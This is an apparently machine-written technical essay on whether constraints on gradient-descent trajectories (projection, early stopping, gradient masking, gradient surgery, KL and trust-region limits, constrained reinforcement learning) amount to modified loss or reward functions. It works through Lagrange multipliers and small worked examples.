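# Are constraints on gradient-descent trajectories just modified training objectives?

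## What it would mean for a training rule to be an objective

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters, and training is the search for parameters that make the function useful. Someone first chooses a loss, or objective, which is a single number that depends on the parameters and is low when the network does well on the training data. (When the number measures success instead of error, people call it a reward, and training raises it.) Gradient descent then changes the parameters in small steps to lower the loss.

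A designer who wants a different network can change the loss, or keep the loss and interfere with the weight updates, for instance by blocking some of them or stopping training early. Researchers disagree about whether such interference always amounts to changing the loss. The question matters in practice for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers intend, because some alignment proposals try to shape a model through the course of its training rather than through what the training rewards.

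### Losses, gradients and paths

Write θ for the whole list of parameters and L(θ) for the loss. A common choice, which Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, also use, is half the sum of the squared gaps between the network's outputs and the correct answers. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly and the others stayed put. As a direction in parameter space, the gradient points where the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent goes the opposite way:

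new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of each step. Repeating the update gives a sequence of parameter values, called the trajectory or path of the run.

If the step size η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, the jumps merge into a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys the equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) derive this equation in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* by rearranging the update so that the change in θ divided by η equals minus the gradient. The left-hand side becomes a derivative as η vanishes. Theorists like gradient flow because calculus applies to it directly. Real runs take finite steps, but for least squares, the fitting of a linear formula by minimising squared errors, the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow over a fixed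 stretch of training shrinks at least in proportion to the step size.

A path rule is any restriction or change that acts on the updates themselves and isn't written as a term of the loss. Projection removes whatever part of an update would break a constraint. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version in which the algorithm takes the full step and then moves to the nearest point of the permitted region. Early stopping ends the run at a chosen time, before the loss reaches its minimum. A trust region caps how far one update may move the model. Masking multiplies parts of the gradient by zero, or by some other weight, so that particular parameters stay fixed or move less.

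In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose a gradient mask for each piece of training data, so that what a small language model learns from stories about forests goes mostly into a designated group of neurons, which they later delete. The masks change how gradients are calculated but not how the network computes its outputs. They describe this as influencing a model's internals "without modifying the loss function", which is true of the code but doesn't settle whether some other loss would have had the same effect.

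### Equal in endpoint, in family or in path

The claim that a path rule "is" a penalty can mean at least three things. Two training rules are equal in endpoint if they finish at the same parameters. They are equal in family if they reach the same set of endpoints as their settings vary. They are equal in path if they pass through the same parameters throughout training.

Two training rules can reach the same endpoint by different paths, even in a network with only two parameters, a and b. Suppose the loss is ½(a − 3)² + ½(b − 4)², which has its minimum at (3, 4), and training starts at (0, 0). Gradient flow goes straight to the minimum, a distance of 5. If a masking rule freezes b until a reaches its best value, then freezes a and trains b, the run goes to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4), a distance of 7. The two paths share only their start and finish, so no one could tell from the finished parameters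 which rule had produced them. But if each run stops halfway along its path, gradient flow leaves the parameters at (1.5, 2) and masking leaves them at (3, 0.5).

An example of equality in family comes from adding a penalty on large parameters, ½λ(a² + b²), to the same loss, where the penalty coefficient λ is a fixed weight. The minimum moves to (3, 4) divided by 1 + λ. As λ grows from zero, this point moves along the straight line from (3, 4) towards the origin. Gradient flow with early stopping covers the same line as the stopping time varies, and stopping at time t matches a penalty with λ = 1/(eᵗ − 1). The exact match depends on the bowl being round. If it were steeper along one axis than the other, early stopping and the penalty would trace different curves. Even where a match in family exists, someone still has to work out which stopping time corresponds to which coefficient.

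*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) gives a case of equality in path. It adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the path so far. Under gradient flow, this penalty pushes directly against the direction of travel, so the run follows its original curve at a different speed and stops where 2λ times the distance travelled equals the size of the gradient. In the round bowl with λ = ½, it stops at (1.5, 2), where the distance travelled and the size of the gradient are both 2.5. The penalty therefore has exactly the same effect on the path as early stopping.

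But the path-length penalty depends on the route as well as on the parameters, so a run that wandered before reaching (1.5, 2) would have a larger penalty there than one that went directly. An objective in the strict sense gives one value for each θ, regardless of how training reached it. By that standard, the path-length penalty is a rule about paths, even though it is written as a loss.

### The triviality problem

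For any finished training run, under any rule, we can define a function that is 0 at the final parameters and 1 everywhere else. The run has minimised that function, so in this sense every training rule has an objective, and the answer to the report's question is trivially yes.

Vardi and Shamir make the point in a footnote to their work on implicit regularisation. When many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, the training algorithm still ends at one of them, and they ask whether some function R explains which one. *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives nearly the same construction, a function with some value c at the outcome and a larger value elsewhere. A survey passage in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) gives a version from decision theory. Expected-utility maximisation,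 the theory that an agent picks whatever scores best on average by some scale of value, can describe any behaviour if the scale applies to whole histories of action, because whatever the agent did can be given the top score.

Such functions predict nothing, because nobody can write one down until the run is over. The question has content only if the candidate objective must be fixed in advance and may not mention the outcome. Zhang and colleagues point out that distance from the starting point meets these conditions in linear regression, because gradient flow ends at the perfect-fit solution nearest to where it began. Anyone can write down this distance before training, for any dataset, and the prediction could turn out wrong.

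There is less agreement about what else the candidate may depend on. Zhang and colleagues allow it to use the parameters and the starting point but not the training data, and Vardi and Shamir likewise begin with functions of the parameters alone. This is a demanding standard, because the loss itself depends on the data. Vardi and Shamir prove that every useful function of this kind can fail even for a single artificial neuron, and they suggest looking next at functions that depend on the data in some simple way. One example is the penalty that Ali and colleagues derive for early-stopped least squares, which uses the input data and the stopping time but not the answers the model has to predict or its final parameters. This seems a fair candidate because a designer could compute it before the run, although it has to be recomputed for each dataset.

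Forbidding a function from mentioning the outcome does not rule out every trivial function. Dauber and colleagues imagine one that is 1 on a negligible set of points that training never reaches, scattered densely among all the others, and 0 everywhere else. Training minimises this function, but the function is uninformative. They exclude it by requiring that any function that penalises a point also penalise the point's near neighbours. They also worry about functions that are legitimate but too weak. For example, an algorithm that can only move within a ball has a "bias" towards points in the ball, but knowing this is little help in predicting which of those points it will pick. They therefore consider all the solutions that do at least as well as the algorithm's own on both the loss and the proposed function. If the function explains why the trained model works on new data, an arbitrary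 choice from that set should work too.

### Measured from a fixed reference or from the previous step

Many restrictions on training have the form "do not move too far", and their effect depends heavily on whether distance is measured from a fixed point or from the current parameters. In the round bowl, if the parameters must stay within distance 1 of the origin, training ends at (0.6, 0.8) however long it runs. If instead no single step may be longer than 1, training still reaches the bottom. With a learning rate of 1, plain gradient descent would get there in one step of length 5, and the capped version takes five steps.

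A limit on the distance between the parameters θ and the origin is a condition on θ. One can check any θ against it before training starts, so it is a natural candidate for rewriting as a term in the loss, whose weight at the solution is a Lagrange multiplier. A cap on step length limits how far θ can move in one update but does not rule out any value of θ.

Ordinary gradient descent already contains something like the step cap. As *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) sets out, each change Δθ minimises

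‖Δθ‖²/2η + L(θ + Δθ)

once a straight-line approximation replaces L. A single step is thus a compromise between lowering the loss and staying near the current point, and η sets the price of moving. But the current point changes after every step and the charge starts again from zero, so it need not keep the run away from the minimum. The same paper goes on to add up the charges and the losses over many steps. The result is an objective for whole paths, a broader notion than a number attached to each θ.

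Both kinds of limit occur together in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for adapting language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model (the "policy") towards answers that the reward model scores highly. To keep the policy from drifting, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it as the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs x, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The penalty limits how far the current policy (P) moves from a fixed reference (Q), typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning began.

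*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses KL divergence differently. Each update improves the policy as much as possible while keeping its divergence from the previous policy below a threshold δ. The next update then measures divergence from the new policy. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, stress that the two comparison policies "serve different purposes". The frozen reference anchors the model to its starting point, while the previous policy generates the current batch of answers and provides the baseline for the current updates. They add that clipping, a less computationally demanding and now common substitute for the trust region, does not limit the policy's total drift. Clipping is also hard to classify under the definitions, because programmers write it as a loss, but the formula contains the previous policy, so the loss changes with each new batch and nobody could have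 specified it before training.

The term "trust region" is used for different kinds of constraint. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "trust-region penalty" for the KL term that pulls towards the fixed reference, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses "trust-region problem" for a limit around the reference model. The term is better kept for its 2015 use, a limit on one update.

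In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL term came to dominate the loss as training went on and the updates dwindled, so the developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also studies these "reference resets". With such resets, the objective is fixed between one reset and the next but not over the whole run. These runs fall between those that never reset, where the reference stays fixed throughout, and those that reset after every update, where the penalty measures only the change from the previous step.

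### Four views

Four views run through the literature, and they are not all rivals (someone could easily hold the second and third together).

- Path rules are objectives in disguise: Ali and colleagues take this line for early stopping in least squares, where they write each point on the path as the solution of its own penalised problem, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes it for KL limits around a reference model.
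- Some path rules have no objective behind them, at least none that passes the test of being fixed in advance and informative, as Dauber and colleagues, Vardi and Shamir and Zhang and colleagues argue.
- A restriction and a penalty can agree in outcome and still differ in what the designer must know and state, which is the position of Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, who point out that a constraint names the level to reach while a penalty coefficient names only a rate of exchange.
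- The objective is itself only one way of producing updates, a view that follows Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, for whom rewards and losses are signals that shape a network and not statements of a goal.

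## Hard limits and projected gradients rewritten as penalties

In many problems, forbidding part of the parameter space leads to the same solution as allowing it and adding a suitable penalty to the loss. This result is much older than neural networks, and it is the starting point for the argument that trajectory constraints are modified objectives.

### Lagrange multipliers

The loss (x − 3)² is smallest at x = 3, but if x can be at most 1, the minimum is at x = 1, the permitted point nearest to 3. The loss has a slope of −4 there, so it would fall further if x could increase. Replacing the limit with an added term, 4x, gives the same minimum, because the term's slope of 4 cancels the loss's slope of −4 at x = 1.

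The number 4 is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. For a loss f(x) and a limit written as g(x) ≤ 0, the Lagrangian is the weighted sum

f(x) + λ g(x)

In the example g(x) = x − 1, and the extra constant of −4 makes no difference to where the minimum lies. At a constrained minimum x\*, as long as the constraints are well behaved there, some multiplier λ\* satisfies four requirements, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

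- ∇f(x\*) + λ\*∇g(x\*) = 0, so the pull of the loss and the push of the constraint balance.
- g(x\*) ≤ 0, so the point obeys the limit.
- λ\* ≥ 0, so the constraint pushes only back into the permitted region.
- λ\*g(x\*) = 0, so a limit that the solution does not touch has no weight. (If the limit were x ≤ 5, the solution would be 3 and the multiplier 0.)

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains the first condition geometrically for constraints of the form h(x) = 0. At the solution, no movement along the constraint surface can lower the loss, so any remaining gradient must be perpendicular to the surface. The multiplier also measures how fast the best achievable loss falls as the limit is loosened. In the example, moving the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers that loss from 4 to 3.9601. The drop is almost exactly the multiplier, 4, times the change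 in the limit, 0.01.

The balance condition guarantees only that x\* is a flat point of the weighted sum, which can be a minimum, a maximum or neither. If the sum is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, then any flat point is a global minimum. Ramirez and colleagues use this to prove that in a convex problem, with the multipliers as penalty coefficients, the constrained minimiser also minimises the penalised loss. Other points may minimise it too. For example, minimising −x subject to x ≤ 1 gives a multiplier of 1, but −x + x is zero everywhere, so every point minimises the penalised loss. Such ties cannot occur if the loss is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches.

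The penalty also reproduces only the endpoint of the limited run. On the round bowl of the previous section, ½(a − 3)² + ½(b − 4)², with a limited to at most 1, gradient flow from (0, 0) heads straight for (3, 4), unaffected by the limit until it meets it at (1, 1.33), then slides along the limit to (1, 4). The multiplier is 2, and adding 2a to the loss moves the bottom of the bowl to (1, 4). But gradient flow on the penalised loss goes straight from (0, 0) to (1, 4), because the penalty acts from the start.

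### Projection as an infinite penalty

Projection has a penalty form that also matches the path. The penalty, which is added to the loss, is 0 inside the allowed set and infinite outside it. Minimising the sum is the same as minimising the loss within the set, since the sum is infinite everywhere else.

An ordinary gradient step minimises ‖Δθ‖²/2η plus a linear approximation of the loss (see the previous section). If we add the infinite penalty to that sum, the best Δθ ends at the permitted point nearest to where the ordinary step would have landed. This is the same as taking the full step and then projecting, so the equivalence holds for every update, whatever the step size.

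*Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) covers the case of gradient flow. The infinite penalty has no gradient at the boundary, so the equation uses the set of vectors pointing perpendicularly outwards, and the flow subtracts the one that cancels the outward motion. *On Constraints in First-Order Optimization* (2021) compares this to mechanics. While a run slides along the boundary, the boundary's force is at right angles to the motion and does no work, so the loss keeps falling. The same paper proves that in continuous time a limit on position is equivalent to a limit on velocity, because never leaving the set amounts to never moving outwards at its edge. The first view depends on this equivalence, which turns a rule about updates into a condition on parameters.

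The loss plus the infinite penalty passes the previous section's tests for a genuine objective, but it does little more than rename the projection. A designer couldn't train on it by computing its gradient, and it doesn't give a finite coefficient to use instead.

### Gradient surgery as a constraint on a second loss

The rewriting is less obvious, and more useful, for rules that mention no allowed region. In gradient surgery a designer has a task loss f and a second loss g to protect, such as the loss on an earlier task. Each update follows the gradient of f after removing the part that lies along the gradient of g:

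dθ/dt = −(∇f − (∇f·∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g)

The dot product ∇f·∇g multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when a step that lowers f also lowers g, and negative when the two losses conflict. The rate at which g changes is the dot product of ∇g with the update:

dg/dt = −∇f·∇g + (∇f·∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ‖∇g‖² = 0

So g keeps its starting value for the whole run. The same calculation for f gives −‖∇f‖² + (∇f·∇g)²/‖∇g‖², which is never positive, because one component of a vector cannot be longer than the vector. The rule therefore minimises f with g held at its starting value.

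Goyens and Feppon (2026), in *The Riemannian Landing Method*, describe the projected direction as descent along the constraint function's current level set. They trace the projection method to work by Rosen in 1960.

Writing the update as −(∇f + λ∇g) gives the multiplier:

λ = −∇f·∇g / ‖∇g‖²

During the run, λ is only an estimate of the Lagrange multiplier. *On Equivalence between Optimality Criteria and Projected Gradient Methods* explains that the formula chooses λ to minimize the length of ∇f + λ∇g, and that λ is a true Lagrange multiplier only where this vector is zero, which is where the run stops.

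The round bowl shows the difference. Let f be the bowl and g = ½(a² + b²), and start at (1, 0). Holding g constant keeps the run on the circle of radius 1, and it moves along the circle to (0.6, 0.8), the point nearest the bottom of the bowl. The coefficient λ rises from 2 at the start to 4 at the end. A fixed penalty of 4g also puts the minimum at (0.6, 0.8), but a run on that loss goes there in a straight line, so g falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and then returns to 0.5.

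Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, take the opposite view, arguing that gradient projection leaves the loss and its minima unchanged and alters only how training optimises the loss. They are right that the function f doesn't change, and a projected run can still stop at any minimum of f. But it can also stop at (0.6, 0.8), where f has a slope of 4. Minimising f alone cannot explain why it stops there. The constrained problem can, but it depends on the starting point because g stays fixed at its initial value. Each initial value of g therefore has its own objective, and whether the projected directions are the gradients of any single function over the whole space is a separate question.

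### Rules that project only when the losses conflict

Several machine-learning methods remove the component of ∇f along ∇g only when ∇f·∇g is negative, so that g may fall but not rise. One is averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM), a method for learning tasks in sequence. Hess and colleagues describe its underlying constrained problem as minimising the loss on the new task while keeping the loss on earlier tasks below its value at the old solution.

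The step-by-step rule is stricter than that problem. Suppose the run on the round bowl starts at (−2, 0), with g as before. Keeping g at or below its starting value would allow any point within distance 2 of the origin, and f is lowest among these at (1.2, 1.6). Gradient flow at first lowers both losses and comes within 1.25 of the origin. From there f and g conflict, so the projection takes effect and the run follows the circle of radius 1.25 to about (0.75, 1). In a run from (2, 0), where g has the same starting value, f and g conflict from the start, and the run reaches (1.2, 1.6). The effective limit therefore depends on how low g falls during the run, which its starting value does not determine.

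The name "gradient surgery" comes from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), whose method, PCGrad, treats the losses symmetrically. When two task gradients conflict, PCGrad projects each one to be perpendicular to the other and then combines them. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) analyses this as a reweighting of the losses, with weights that change during training and are partly random when there are more than two tasks. With two tasks, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if one is much larger and the sum of the losses could still fall. For the losses (x − 1)² and (x − 3)², gradient flow under this rule stops at 1 if it starts from 0 and at 3 if it starts from 5. The sum has its minimum at 2, and no single pair of fixed weights gives both stopping points.

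*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) goes further and objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse. The two papers are compatible. PCGrad's update at each step is the gradient of some weighted sum, but we can't tell from this which sum the whole run minimises.

### Finite steps, minibatches and frozen directions

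The argument that projection holds g constant assumed infinitely small steps. *Accelerated First-Order Optimization under Nonlinear Constraints* (2023) points out that limits on position and limits on velocity are no longer equivalent in discrete time, because the permitted directions are only a straight-line approximation to the permitted set. On the circle of radius 1, a first step with a learning rate of 0.1 goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4) and raises g from 0.5 to 0.58. With a learning rate of 0.01, g rises only to 0.5008. The error per step shrinks with the square of the learning rate, but a fixed stretch of training then takes more steps, so the total drift shrinks roughly in proportion to the learning rate.

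Goyens and Feppon describe methods from the 1970s that add a second component to each update, pointing back towards the constraint surface. In the continuous version, any deviation from the surface decays exponentially. With this correction, training approaches the constraint but need not satisfy it at every moment.

Minibatches, the small random samples from which training usually estimates its gradients, cause a different error. Suppose ∇f and ∇g point in opposite directions, so that an exact projection would cancel the whole update. If the estimate of ∇g is off by 30 degrees either way, the projection leaves a quarter of the motion along the true ∇g. This remaining motion is in the same direction in both cases, so it adds up over many batches instead of averaging out.

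Freezing the protected direction changes the constraint. If training computes ∇g once, at (1, 0), and uses it for the rest of the run, the rule blocks all movement in a. The run then goes to (1, 4), and g rises from 0.5 to 8.5. Training still minimises f under a constraint, but it holds a at 1 instead of holding g at 0.5 as the designer intended. Because the constraint surface is now flat, finite steps obey the constraint exactly.

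*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) has to use stored directions because it assumes that the data from earlier tasks are gone, so their gradients can't be recomputed at the new parameters. *Local vs Global continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows when this is good enough. Near the earlier solutions, a move Δ increases the loss on old tasks by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where the matrix H contains the average curvature of the old losses. Orthogonal gradient descent keeps this quantity at zero, while elastic weight consolidation, a penalty method, adds an estimate of it to the new loss. In this region, the path rule and the penalty are the hard and soft forms of one objective, as the first view claims.

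The approximation fails far from the old solutions. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of 20 digit-recognition tasks, each with the images rotated by a different angle, and measured how much accuracy on earlier tasks had dropped by the end. They raised the learning rate to make the parameters travel further. With orthogonal gradient descent, the average drop grew from 16 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 to 30 points at 0.1. With A-GEM, which keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients at the current parameters, it grew only from 12 to 16. The contrast was weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 there increased forgetting by about 10 points with stored gradients and 7 with recomputed ones. Stale directions also matter in language models. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang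 and colleagues (2026) found that a model scored 1.50 per cent on a test of factual questions when the protected subspace was never refreshed, against 3.35 per cent when it was refreshed every five steps.

### Where every fixed coefficient fails

Neural network losses are not convex, and without convexity the balance of slopes does not guarantee a minimum. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate this with an example adapted from Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2 and some ε between 0 and 1. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest x within the limit, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5 this is π/6, where the loss is about 0.866.

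The penalised version is cos x + c sin x. It is concave over the range for every c ≥ 0, so its minimum lies at one end. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x = 0 is below the limit but the loss is as high as possible. The two ends tie when c is exactly 1, so no value of c puts the minimum at arcsin ε.

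Using the true Lagrange multiplier doesn't help. For ε = 0.5 the multiplier is about 0.577, and the slope of cos x + 0.577 sin x is zero at the constrained solution, π/6. But π/6 is the maximum of the penalised loss over the whole range, so gradient descent that starts slightly to either side moves away from it.

The reason is the shape of the trade-off between the two quantities. Over the range of x, the plot of sin x against cos x is a quarter-circle that bulges away from the origin. Points with the same penalised loss, cos x + c sin x, lie on a straight line, and minimising the loss means sliding that line towards the origin as far as it can go while still touching the curve. Because the curve bulges outwards, the last contact is always at an end. In the first example, the plot of (x − 3)² against x bends the other way, so changing the coefficient tilts the line and can move the last contact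 to any point between the two extremes. Ramirez and colleagues give the general rule that fixed coefficients can reach only the parts of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the boundary a string would follow if pulled tight beneath the curve. They add that checking the shape near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

The duality gap measures the size of this failure. For each λ, the minimum of cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5) is a lower bound on the best loss achievable under the constraint. The highest of these bounds is 0.5, at λ = 1, and the best constrained loss is 0.866, so the gap is 0.366. In the convex example, the best bound and the best loss are both 4, so the gap is zero.

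With projection, a run that starts at x = 0.3 moves right until it reaches π/6 and stays there. So a simple path rule reaches a point that no fixed weighted sum of the loss and the constraint function can reach.

### Multipliers that change during training

One reply is to let training find the multiplier. The constrained problem is equivalent to a game in which one player chooses x to minimise f(x) + λ(g(x) − ε) and the other chooses λ ≥ 0 to maximise it. The second player can make the value infinite by raising λ without bound if x breaks the limit, but otherwise can do no better than set λ = 0. The maximum over λ is therefore f(x) plus the infinite penalty that represented projection.

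Gradient descent-ascent plays this game one small move at a time:

λ ← max(0, λ + η′(g(x) − ε))

x ← x − η(∇f(x) + λ∇g(x))

The multiplier usually starts at zero, rises while x violates the limit and falls when there is slack. For (x − 3)² with x ≤ 1, and suitable step sizes, the multiplier settles at 4. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) calls this the standard scheme of its kind in constrained deep learning. Each update of x is an ordinary gradient step on a penalised loss, and setting η′ to zero keeps the penalty fixed. Otherwise, the penalty coefficient changes in response to x during the run, so the procedure as a whole does not descend one fixed loss and counts as a path rule.

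Plain descent-ascent also fails on the cosine example. The weighted sum is a hump for every λ, so the x-updates always push away from the solution. Ramirez and colleagues report that runs either circle the solution or get stuck at an end of the range. More generally, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that the method has a convergence guarantee only for solutions that are also local minima of the Lagrangian in x.

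The augmented Lagrangian repairs this by adding a squared penalty for violations, ½k(g(x) − ε)² for an equality constraint, with a one-sided version for inequality constraints. The penalty is zero at the solution, so it doesn't change the balance of slopes there, but it bends the graph upwards. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, any k above about 1.54 turns the top of the hump at π/6 into the bottom of a dip. A popular alternative updates the multiplier using the latest change in the violation as well as its running total. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also prove that this is equivalent to the augmented method when training takes one gradient step per multiplier update. Updating multipliers this way, Ramirez and colleagues recovered arcsin ε at every ε they tried.

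When the projected gradient used in gradient surgery is combined with a corrective step that descends ½(g − ε)², the result is a gradient step on an augmented Lagrangian. Its multiplier is −∇f·∇g/‖∇g‖², recalculated at each point. Projection with a correction can therefore be the same algorithm as a penalty with a changing coefficient. Goyens and Feppon prove a general form of this equivalence.

### Penalties that start at the limit

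A fixed multiplier can also get around the counterexample. With λ frozen at 0.577 and k at 2, the augmented Lagrangian is a fixed loss with a local minimum at π/6. But finding that value of λ requires solving the problem first. Classical penalty methods, which Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt from their criticism, don't need this value because they penalize only the amount by which x exceeds the limit.

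The usual penalty is the square of the excess over the limit. For the limit sin x ≤ 0.5, minimising cos x + ½k·max(0, sin x − 0.5)² gives sin x ≈ 0.569 for k = 10 and 0.506 for k = 100. The solution always overshoots a little because the penalty has zero slope at the limit, so it cannot balance the slope of the loss there. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves the matching general result for equality constraints. If the weight on the squared violation grows without bound, then under certain assumptions the points that the method approaches satisfy the Lagrange conditions.

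A penalty proportional to the excess removes the overshoot. The loss cos x + 2·max(0, sin x − 0.5) has its global minimum at exactly π/6, and the minimum stays there for any coefficient above about 1.73. This works because points inside the limit incur no penalty, which puts the solution at an end of the trade-off curve, where a straight line can touch it. The loss is finite and fixed before training, and specifying it requires only the limit and a large enough coefficient, although finding such a coefficient in a real network has drawbacks of its own. The cosine example therefore rules out weighted sums of f and g, but not objectives in general.

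Penalties and projection can lead to different results even when they share a minimum. With a coefficient of 2, the penalised loss has a peak at x ≈ 1.11, and a run that starts beyond it moves to π/2 and stays there, violating the limit. Projection would move the same run to π/6 on its first step.

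## Whether constraints on an agent's behaviour reduce to a reward

Some constraints apply to what a trained agent does, such as how often a robot enters a dangerous area. Replacing them with a reward would be convenient, because reinforcement learning algorithms already maximise rewards. The cosine example suggests that fixed weights can fail when a problem is not convex. Constrained reinforcement learning is also not convex, but fixed weights fail there for a different reason.

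Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads, perhaps randomly, to the next state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(π) is the expected total reward, where a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. A constrained problem has several rewards, each with its own value:

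maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

### Why the duality gap is zero

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if it passes through two doors, and can reach the second only through the first. A policy of always going through earns 1, and a policy of never going through earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that goes through each door it reaches with probability ½, so it earns ¼ on average. In a convex maximisation problem, the averaged policy would earn at least ½, the average of the two original rewards, so this problem is not convex in the action probabilities.

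But the agent can earn ½ by tossing a coin at the start and then following one of the two policies throughout. It can also earn ½ without remembering the coin toss, by passing the first door with probability ½ and always passing the second. Szepesvári shows in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that a memoryless policy can always replace the coin toss in this way. In each state, it takes each action as often as the coin-tossing agent does when in that state.

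So if two policies achieve different lists of values (V₀, V₁, …, Vₘ), then for any weighted average of those lists, some policy achieves it. The set of achievable lists is therefore convex, even though the values are not a convex function of the policy. This means the trade-off curve can't bulge toward worse outcomes, as the quarter-circle did in the cosine example.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) turn this into a proof in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They describe each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. All the values are linear in this measure, and the possible measures form a convex set. The gap is then zero if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy exceeds every threshold (Slater's condition).

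The theorem covers all possible policies, whereas a neural network can represent only some. Suppose the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of ε in each state. These errors add up because they change which states the agent reaches later, but discounting limits the resulting error in the occupation measure to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for γ = 0.99. Paternain and colleagues conclude that, for a given discount factor, the loss from using a network is at most proportional to ε. They concede that many networks in use don't meet the condition, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Such a network could not represent an even split between sharp left and sharp right.

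### Constraints as changes to the reward

The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is V₀ + Σλᵢ(Vᵢ − cᵢ). Expectations add, so for fixed multipliers this equals, up to a constant, the value of a single weighted reward:

r₀ + λ₁r₁ + … + λₘrₘ

Maximising the Lagrangian is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning, so any standard algorithm works. An outer loop adjusts the multipliers, as in gradient descent-ascent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a "learned price" of violation.

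Paternain and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated agent that had to cross a river while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When they used a shortest-path algorithm to find the exact best policy for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When they took only a single gradient step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. Forcing the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

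*A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) extends the idea to other kinds of constraint. A minimum on how often the agent takes some action in some state becomes a bonus for taking it, and a maximum becomes a penalty. A limit on abrupt changes becomes a penalty on moves between states. Training adjusts the sizes of these terms along with the policy. Constraints that the best policy satisfies by a margin generally leave the reward unchanged, and if no policy can satisfy a constraint, its term grows without bound.

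De Cooman and Suykens prove that the solution to the constrained problem picks the highest-valued actions under the final modified reward. They also conclude the converse, that any policy that always picks such actions solves the constrained problem, but their theorems don't establish this. Other policies may do equally well under the modified reward and still violate the constraints. The result therefore supports the view that constraints are just modified objectives less strongly than it seems to.

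### A task that no weighting specifies

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple task in which this happens. An agent monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, which connect only through a base, R₀. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The values are undiscounted long-run fractions of time.

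One solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability in every state. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place. No policy can do better, because the two requirements take up two thirds of its time.

A weighted reward for this task assigns 1 to each step at the base, λ₁ to each step in R₁ and λ₂ to each step in R₂. The result depends on the weights.

| Weights | What maximises the weighted reward | Why it fails |
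|---|---|---|
| λ₁ and λ₂ differ | Spending no time in the region with the lower weight | One region gets no monitoring |
| Equal, below 1 | Spending half the time at the base | The regions need two thirds and get half |
| Equal, above 1 | Spending no time at the base | A third was possible |
| Both exactly 1 | Any policy at all | Policies that ignore a region also qualify |

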